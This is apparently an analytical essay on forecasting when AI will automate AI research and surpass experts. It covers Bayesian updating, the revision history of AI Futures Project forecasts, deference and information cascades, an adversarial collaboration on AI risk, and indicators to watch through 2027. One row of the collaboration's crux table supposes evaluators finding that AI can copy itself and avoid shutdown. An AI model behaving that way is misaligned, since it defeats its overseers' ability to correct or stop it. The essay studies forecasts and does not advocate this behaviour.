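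Clark argues that AI research resembles building with Lego more than discovering relativity. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and scale again. Ideas as big as the transformer are rare, so AI might improve itself without having any. This is a good argument that AI will speed up research. It is a weaker argument that AI will do the research without people, because that won't happen if even 1% of the work needs an insight that only a person can supply. Clark could reply that building a slightly better successor takes only engineering. That would make his forecast more plausible, but its coming true would matter less, because it wouldn't show that AI could keep improving itself for long.

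The routes also help show what a new piece of evidence bears on. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled bears directly on when AI could take over AI research. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it has no bearing on what follows. Many people who forecast later dates think that AI able to do AI research would still lack data from other fields, which METR didn't study. Suppose the finding triples someone's chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 from 20% to 60%. If she sees an 80% chance that AI better than top experts at everything would then follow within the year, her forecast for such AI rises from 16% to 48%. If she puts that chance at 10%, her forecast rises from 2% to 6%.

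Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the finding strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with computing power held fixed. He and Tadepalli agree that one observation can have a large likelihood ratio for one claim and a small one for the next, but they disagree about whether the second ratio is distinguishable from 1. They also consider different obstacles. Davidson is concerned with the strength of the feedback loop, and Tadepalli with everything outside AI research that a loop might not reach.

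### The same number held firmly or loosely

Two people who both forecast 60% may respond very differently to the same news. Suppose that a year from now AI agents are still no better at choosing which experiments to run. One forecaster believes this judgment is the main thing AI lacks. She considers the result six times as probable if the event won't happen by her deadline as if it will, so her odds fall from 1.5 to 0.25 and her forecast from 60% to 20%. Another, who relies on long trends in spending and test scores, considers the result only 1.25 times as probable and lowers the forecast to 55%.

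A forecaster can reasonably change her forecast a lot in response to new evidence, but the average of her possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, has to equal her present one. Suppose she is at 60% now, gives a bad result a 30% chance, and would fall to 20% if it happened. She then has to rise to about 77% after a good result, since 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 77% is about 60%. If she would stay at 60% after a good result, she should be at 48% today.

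Abram Demski describes a less stable forecast than this. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he admits that his median date for superintelligence has depended on whom he talked to last. It was decades away after he talked with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talked with Kokotajlo. He entered the debate partly to find out whether he could defend the early date or would change his mind again. A conversation can supply new arguments, but a good argument should still count after he hears the opposite case. If half of his conversations left him at 60% for superintelligence by some date and the other half left him at 10%, 35% would summarize his beliefs better than either number.

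### Learning and overreaction in revised dates

The AI Futures Project has published its members' forecast dates as they changed over time, along with many of their reasons. The medians below are for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and come from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group worked out some of the older medians from forecasts about slightly different events.

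| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In April 2026 both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half. In November the group's members put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

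Some apparent revisions come from comparing two different statistics. *AI 2027* was named after the year Kokotajlo thought most likely (his mode). His median, the date by which he gave even odds, had already slipped to 2028 when the scenario came out, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. The Guardian and other newspapers later compared his old mode with a new median and reported that he had postponed the end of humanity. His forecast had moved later, by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, but those articles should have measured the change from his old median.

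A forecast can move later partly because time has passed. If the chance of the event is the same every year, the median date moves back one month for every month that passes without the event. This explains at most nine months of Kokotajlo's two-and-a-half-year shift, so the rest must have another cause.

Repeated moves in one direction, like those in AI Impacts's surveys, suggest that a forecaster reacts too slowly, while moves that usually reverse suggest overreaction. Lifland's published medians moved earlier five times in a row from 2021 to April 2025, which suggests he reacted too slowly. Kokotajlo's moved earlier four times, later four times, and then earlier again in 2026, so over periods of a year or two he also seems to have updated too little each time. Over the whole period, though, he went from 2027 to the end of 2030 and back to about even odds for 2027 or soon after, which looks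 more like overreaction. A dozen moves are too few to distinguish slow reaction from overreaction, especially since a forecaster can report one change of mind over several updates.

The reasons for the changes are more informative than the count. In 2022, Lifland moved his date from 2060 to 2050 because AI had beaten his forecasts on two tests, which is plainly learning. In July 2025, he moved his date later, partly because the group had corrected its model, which is also learning, although about the model rather than the world. He attributes his move from 2038 to 2035 at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner.

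AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in significant part because the group expected AI to speed up research less before then. Eleven months later, METR's estimate of that speed-up moved the dates earlier again. If one measurement can reverse a shift of years, the group was too confident in the 2025 model's assumption, even though it could hardly have known what METR would find.

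A rough way to check the size of a revision is to compare its square with the total expected before the outcome is known. Because well-made revisions aren't predictable from earlier ones, their squares should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo lowered his probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23% in August. From 23%, the expected total is 0.23 × 0.77, or 0.177. A move to 35%, the bottom of the November range, would account for 0.12², or 0.014, of that total. A move to 65% would account for 0.42², or 0.176, nearly all the squared movement he should have expected over the remaining sixteen months.

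These moves require evidence with likelihood ratios of 1.8 and 6.2. A ratio of 1.8 is easy to accept for a surprise as big as METR's. A ratio of 6.2 is possible, since an occasional shock can be well above the average, but it is hard to justify with a single estimate that METR itself gave as anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

Observers disagree about who got it wrong. Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, now thinks people are updating too fast. Thezvi thinks a big change of mind in November is a sign of an earlier mistake. That is too harsh on people who had discounted the companies' own claims of acceleration. If a company would claim a large speed-up 90% of the time when it is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, the claim multiplies the odds of a real speed-up by only 1.5. If METR would confirm a real speed-up 70% of the time and an unreal one 20% of the time, its confirmation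 multiplies the odds by 3.5, so a larger update was reasonable. The true multiplier is probably lower than 3.5, because METR depended on Anthropic for its data.

### Deference, selection and money

Most people's forecasts rely partly on other people's forecasts, and Kokotajlo was unusually open about this in his August calculation. He put coding uplift at 2 and assumed full automation would arrive when it reached 20, with the excess over 1 doubling at a steady rate. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂19, or about 4.2, doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would put full automation in November 2027. He used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who felt growth was slower, and got May 2028. Deference therefore made his forecast more bearish by up to six months.

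The AI Futures Project also gives a little weight to the fact that some researchers at AI companies expect their own work to be automated soon. It reasons that if nobody at the companies expected this by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the existence of some who do must count in favour. The logic is sound, but the effect is tiny, because among thousands of researchers a few would expect early automation whether or not it was coming. If the chance of finding some were 99% with early automation coming and 95% without it, finding them would raise the odds of early automation by only about 4%. The proportion of researchers who expect it would be far more useful.

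Selection makes even the proportion hard to interpret, because people who think AGI is near have more reason to join an AI company or a group that worries about AI than people who doubt it. In 2021 Lifland assumed that people in AI safety leaned towards early dates and adjusted his forecast to account for this. His median was then 2060, so a forecaster can fairly correct for bias and still be far too late by his own later standards. Agreement is also weaker evidence within a close group than among strangers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small world, and two of its prominent members, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other.

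Benson-Tilsen worries more about deference than most, which makes him reluctant to give numbers at all. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he notices that the people he meets give many different reasons for expecting AGI soon. This could mean that there are many good reasons, that these people share an underlying reason he hasn't understood, that he meets an unusual selection of people, or that they absorbed the conclusion first and found reasons later.

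He also fears information cascades, in which people copy a conclusion without its evidence. For example, people in a line might each receive a private hint that favors "soon" or "late" by 2 to 1, then announce in turn which they believe. If the first two say "soon", the odds are 4 to 1 for "soon" before the third person considers her own hint. Even if her hint points to "late", the odds are still 2 to 1 for "soon", so she says "soon". Everyone after her is in the same position, so a hundred people may agree on the evidence of only two hints.

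His other objection is that a probability doesn't show the model behind it. It combines things the forecaster understands with things she doesn't, such as how many people will be doing original AI research in fifteen years. He is right, but that is a reason to publish more than the number. Readers who know that a bull's 60% came from 0.7, 0.8 and 0.15 can replace the input they disagree with. If forecasters also stated the likelihood ratio they assign to evidence they gathered themselves, others could combine the ratios without counting shared evidence more than once.

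Clark's financial motives are hard to interpret. He co-founded Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ETV Bharat, and investors may pay more for a company whose product could soon build its own successor. But the same claim invites regulation. Anthropic's official position is also more cautious than Clark's. Its *When AI builds itself*, which came out a month after his essay, says such self-improvement is "not inevitable" and gives the year of its arrival as "20XX".

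Bears have financial interests too. LeCun's company benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. Hanania observes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who regard AI as a normal technology look to markets, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to the industry. His own skeptical post carries a paid advertisement from Mechanize, an AI company co-founded by Ege Erdil, who is bearish. Mechanize could therefore want Hanania to lean either way.

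Clark says his forecast relies mainly on public information. Others can check the tests he cites, so readers can largely ignore his position at Anthropic when they judge those tests. His position does matter for the step from those tests to 60%, because that step was his own judgment. A motive makes an opinion weaker evidence, since the person might have said the same thing anyway.

### How little one outcome reveals

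The outcome at the deadline will settle less than people expect. Suppose a bull gives the event a 60% chance and a bear gives it 10%. If it happens, the result favours the bull by a factor of 6 (0.6/0.1), and someone who had trusted them equally should now put 86% of her trust in the bull. If it doesn't, the result favours the bear by a factor of only 2.25 (0.9/0.4), and she should put 69% of her trust in the bear. A bull who misses once can fairly say that he had allowed a 40% chance of missing.

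Three misses of this kind would favour the bear by a factor of 2.25³, or about 11, but only if the questions were unrelated. Three forecasts that all depend on current methods being enough would fail together, so they would provide little more evidence than one miss. If the event doesn't happen in 2027, that would be weaker evidence than a single miss of this kind. Clark gives the event a 30% chance that year, so against a bear who gives it 5%, its absence would favour the bear by a factor of only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4.

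## Observations that would separate the two cases

Checking forecasts at a single deadline settles little, so it helps to look for questions that can be answered sooner and whose answers would bring bulls and bears closer together, though good ones are rare.

Suppose a bull sees a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most expert work within five years, and a bear sees a 12% chance. The bull also sees a 70% chance that AI will reliably complete month-long projects by the end of 2027, and would raise the five-year forecast to 75% if that happened and lower it to 25% if it didn't. The bear sees a 10% chance of that, and would move to 48% if it happened and 8% if it didn't. Their five-year forecasts are now 48 points apart, and the gap would shrink to 27 points if AI succeeded and 17 if it failed.

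This works because the bull and the bear disagree about how likely success is. Suppose they instead gave the same probability to some event, such as a new record on a coding test. Each person's forecast, averaged over the possible outcomes using that probability, must equal their present forecast, so the gap between them must also average out to the present gap. The record could bring them closer only if its absence would push them further apart.

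Most news therefore changes little. Often both sides expected it, and at other times one side can fit it into its existing forecast, as Ruthenis could with higher scores. Bulls can do the same with failures, by treating the useless evaluation designs in METR's tests as a weakness that next year's training will fix.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks on it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

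The skeptics and the worried disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. That is a different question from how fast AI will improve, so the results apply only indirectly to bulls and bears. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the worried.

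Participants debated on a forum and in video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. They and the researchers produced about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the chance that an event would happen, usually by 2030, and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated what each person's forecast of catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen. The table gives each group's medians for five of the questions.

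| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: catastrophe if yes / no | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: catastrophe if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| AI reaches a set level in coding | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
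| Respected alignment researchers change their views | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

The question about AI copying itself was the best at narrowing the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. The mathematics question was a poor crux, and if this year's proofs satisfy its terms, the participants' answers imply that the news should barely change either group's forecasts.

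Each group also said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. That is reasonable if the peers would do so only because of new evidence, but a group whose members all wait for one another will react late to that evidence.

By the end of the collaboration, the skeptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited how governments and the public had responded to AI. Each group could accurately list the other's main arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* traces part of the disagreement to how people weigh evidence. The worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the skeptics wanted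 demonstrations and assumed that the world usually changes slowly.

Bulls and bears should be able to find better cruxes than these. A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, so someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later reaching 1% or higher. A bear at 12% can give up to a 24% chance to later reaching 50%. Events by 2027 also matter more to a forecast for the next five years than to one for 2100.

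Discussion alone probably won't resolve the disagreement, though. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of debate in the institute's 2022 tournament didn't materially change the forecasts of either specialists or superforecasters. Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration on research questions report more change. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% called it complicated. But those scholars could run studies to test their theories, which forecasters can't do for events in 2030.

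### Erdil and Barnett

In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI colleagues Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett compared their forecasts of when AI would push economic growth above 5% a year. Barnett's median was 10 to 15 years away and Erdil's was 30 to 35, although they worked from the same data. Neither forecast directly contradicts the five-year bull case, which doesn't depend on economic growth.

They disagreed mainly about agency, meaning the ability to keep to a plan, notice when it isn't working and change it. Erdil thought this was a much harder problem than mathematics or coding. One of his examples was a puzzle with 16 numbered files, one of which contains a password. The rules say that if any file is empty, all lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must be in file 16, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. The models he discussed opened files at random. In another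 puzzle, finding the password among ten files paid $3, but opening each file cost $1. Searching until the password is found costs $5.50 on average, so a sensible player declines, but the models played anyway.

Barnett had also seen AI agents get stuck in silly loops, but he thought developers might fix this within a few years. AI had become good at games, language and mathematics once developers found the right method for each and applied enough computing power. If agency was the last missing ability, or one of the last two, AI could gain it the same way.

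Erdil answered that computing power had grown a billionfold during the decade of those three successes, or about a thousandfold for each. He expected perhaps another thousandfold by 2030, which at that rate would be enough for one more success, and that success might not be agency. He also suspected that more than two abilities were missing, because each success had exposed new obstacles.

Erdil moved his date for AI that can do any remote job from about 2064 to about 2055, partly because AI's mathematical ability and revenue had grown faster than he expected. Barnett asked why, if he kept moving his dates earlier, he didn't go all the way to a 10- to 15-year forecast. Erdil said he would have chosen an earlier date based on revenue alone, but he saw no comparable trend in agency.

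Revenue has since passed another of his markers, a guess that AI companies might earn $30–100 billion a year within a decade. OpenAI and Anthropic together have already passed the top of that range. There is now also some evidence of a trend in agency. OpenAI's agents complete far more long research tasks than they did in March, which favours Barnett, but they are barely more dependable on short ones, which is closer to what Erdil, who remains a bear, expected.

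### Newman's checklist

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), Steve Newman named results that would count for each side. He described the slowest and fastest paths he could defend, then listed what outsiders should see if AI was on the fast one. On the slow path, AI helps with well-defined problems but has had no world-changing effect by 2035. Even on the fast path, he found AGI hard to imagine before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, which covers more than expert mental work.

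He expected the fast path to bring major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Two are clearly met, as scores on very hard tests such as FrontierMath have risen sharply and the largest technology companies have kept increasing their capital spending rapidly. A third is partly met, since people now give agents tasks that take humans several hours, though the agents still fail at most of them.

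The evidence for the fast path is weaker on two other items in Newman's checklist. The first is that the training methods that worked in mathematics and coding extend to tasks without clear right answers. METR's tests of evaluation design suggest that this hasn't happened much. The second is about one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, preferably one that lets AI keep learning as it works. Outsiders can't score this reliably because companies keep their newest training methods secret. His checklist therefore puts AI somewhere between the two paths.

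Newman thought the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, but he doubted that outsiders could see it. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since given them a partial view. Even on Newman's slow path, though, AI doubles the speed of the researchers who look for breakthroughs. The labor uplift implied by METR's range of figures could be as low as twofold, so a bear can accept METR's finding without abandoning the slow path.

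### Tests that amount to AGI

Ruthenis listed observations that would change his mind. A critic commenting on *A Bear Case* summarized them as AI finishing a Pokémon game on the first attempt, solving coding, or making people unnecessary in decisions. The critic objected that such an AI would practically be AGI already, and that Ruthenis had therefore named no intermediate step.

Another commenter defended him, arguing that people were wrong to think chess and the Turing test required general intelligence, so the tests AI has yet to pass are naturally the ones close to AGI. The commenter accepted that nobody may therefore be able to tell that AGI is imminent until the last moment. This is a fair defence of the list, but it weakens the bear case, because if the signs appear only at the end, their absence today is little evidence of whether AGI is two years away or twenty.

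A more useful test came out of an exchange between Ruthenis and a commenter whose median forecast was 2028. They agreed that AI mainly needs to get better at staying on course through long tasks of many kinds. The commenter expected training on varied tasks to produce a general skill. Ruthenis expected each increase in task length to require steeply growing amounts of computing power, without the model ever learning to stay on course indefinitely. Developers could test these predictions by recording how much training each doubling of the time horizon takes.

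The choice of long task matters too. A third commenter distinguished projects that a capable newcomer could take over halfway through from those that depend on months of accumulated knowledge that isn't on the internet. He expected AI to manage the first kind, so success there wouldn't change his mind.

Some skeptics have set lower bars. One on LessWrong said that a time horizon beyond 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would be enough. METR measured a horizon of 16 hours this year, but on tasks much tidier than most real work, so both sides can still argue about whether AI has met the condition. Another LessWrong skeptic admitted to underestimating reasoning models and became more convinced that companies can turn money into more capable AI, but still saw long sequences of decisions as AI's greatest weakness.

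### The least impressive thing AI won't do

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky described asking a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not achieve within two years. Most of the panel thought AGI was very far off. After a silence, two answered. One said a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said AI would not score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" must be the trophy.

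The best score at the time was between 50% and 60%, and it rose to about 70% within months. Language models passed 90% in 2019, around the end of the two-year period. The dishwasher example involves physical work, so it isn't relevant to the five-year bull case.

Yudkowsky was too harsh in taking the silence as a sign that the panel had no real model of how AI would progress. Naming the *least* impressive feat requires searching through everything AI might do, and a wrong answer is embarrassing. Someone can also have good reasons for a distant date, such as expecting several obstacles, without knowing which small problem will be solved next. But the question is worth asking in advance, because answering it commits a bear to a prediction about something short of AGI.

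Bulls likewise need to name the most modest result that they are confident AI *will* achieve within two years and whose absence would substantially lower their forecasts. Many can say only that they would reconsider if AGI failed to arrive on time, as with Clark's forecast for the end of 2028. This test has the same fault as one that AI can pass only by being AGI, because neither produces a result until the forecast comes due.

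### What to watch in 2027

The expectations below follow from each side's arguments and are not published forecasts. The figures for long tasks assume the bull's trend, in which the 80% time horizon doubles every four months. In tests, the horizon would then grow from three hours in April 2026 to about 96 hours by the end of 2027. On OpenAI's real research tasks, it would grow from roughly 16 minutes in October 2026 to about three hours by the end of 2027. If the horizon doubled every seven months instead, it would reach only 22 hours in tests by then.

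The second-laboratory result would mostly bear on the disagreement about automated AI research. A bear like Erdil could accept that the pace had doubled everywhere and still expect agency to take decades, but he would have trouble reconciling that forecast with an agent that learned an unfamiliar job as well as a new employee does.

| Observation by the end of 2027 | What a bull should expect | What a bear should expect |
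|---|---|---|
| **Research judgment:** agents work alone on unpublished questions, and the original researchers judge the results | The researchers accept a good share of the results, and agents abandon failing approaches by themselves | Agents do the engineering, but the researchers still reject most results |
| **Reliability on long work:** the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time | About 96 hours in tests and three hours on real tasks, with some successes on month-long projects that a newcomer couldn't take over | At most about 22 hours in tests and under an hour on real tasks |
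| **Learning on the job:** an agent does one unfamiliar job for several months | It improves about as much as a new employee, without its developer retraining it | It repeats old mistakes, or improves only when its developer retrains it |
| **Pace at a second laboratory:** outside evaluators repeat METR's assessment at OpenAI or Google | Close to twice the earlier pace, with AI as the main cause | Little above the earlier pace, with Anthropic's doubling partly a recovery from a slow period |
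| **Returns on training compute:** a developer trains a model with about ten times as much computing power | Clear gains on work that a computer can't check, as well as in mathematics and coding | Gains mostly on checkable work, with each doubling of the time horizon costing much more than the last |
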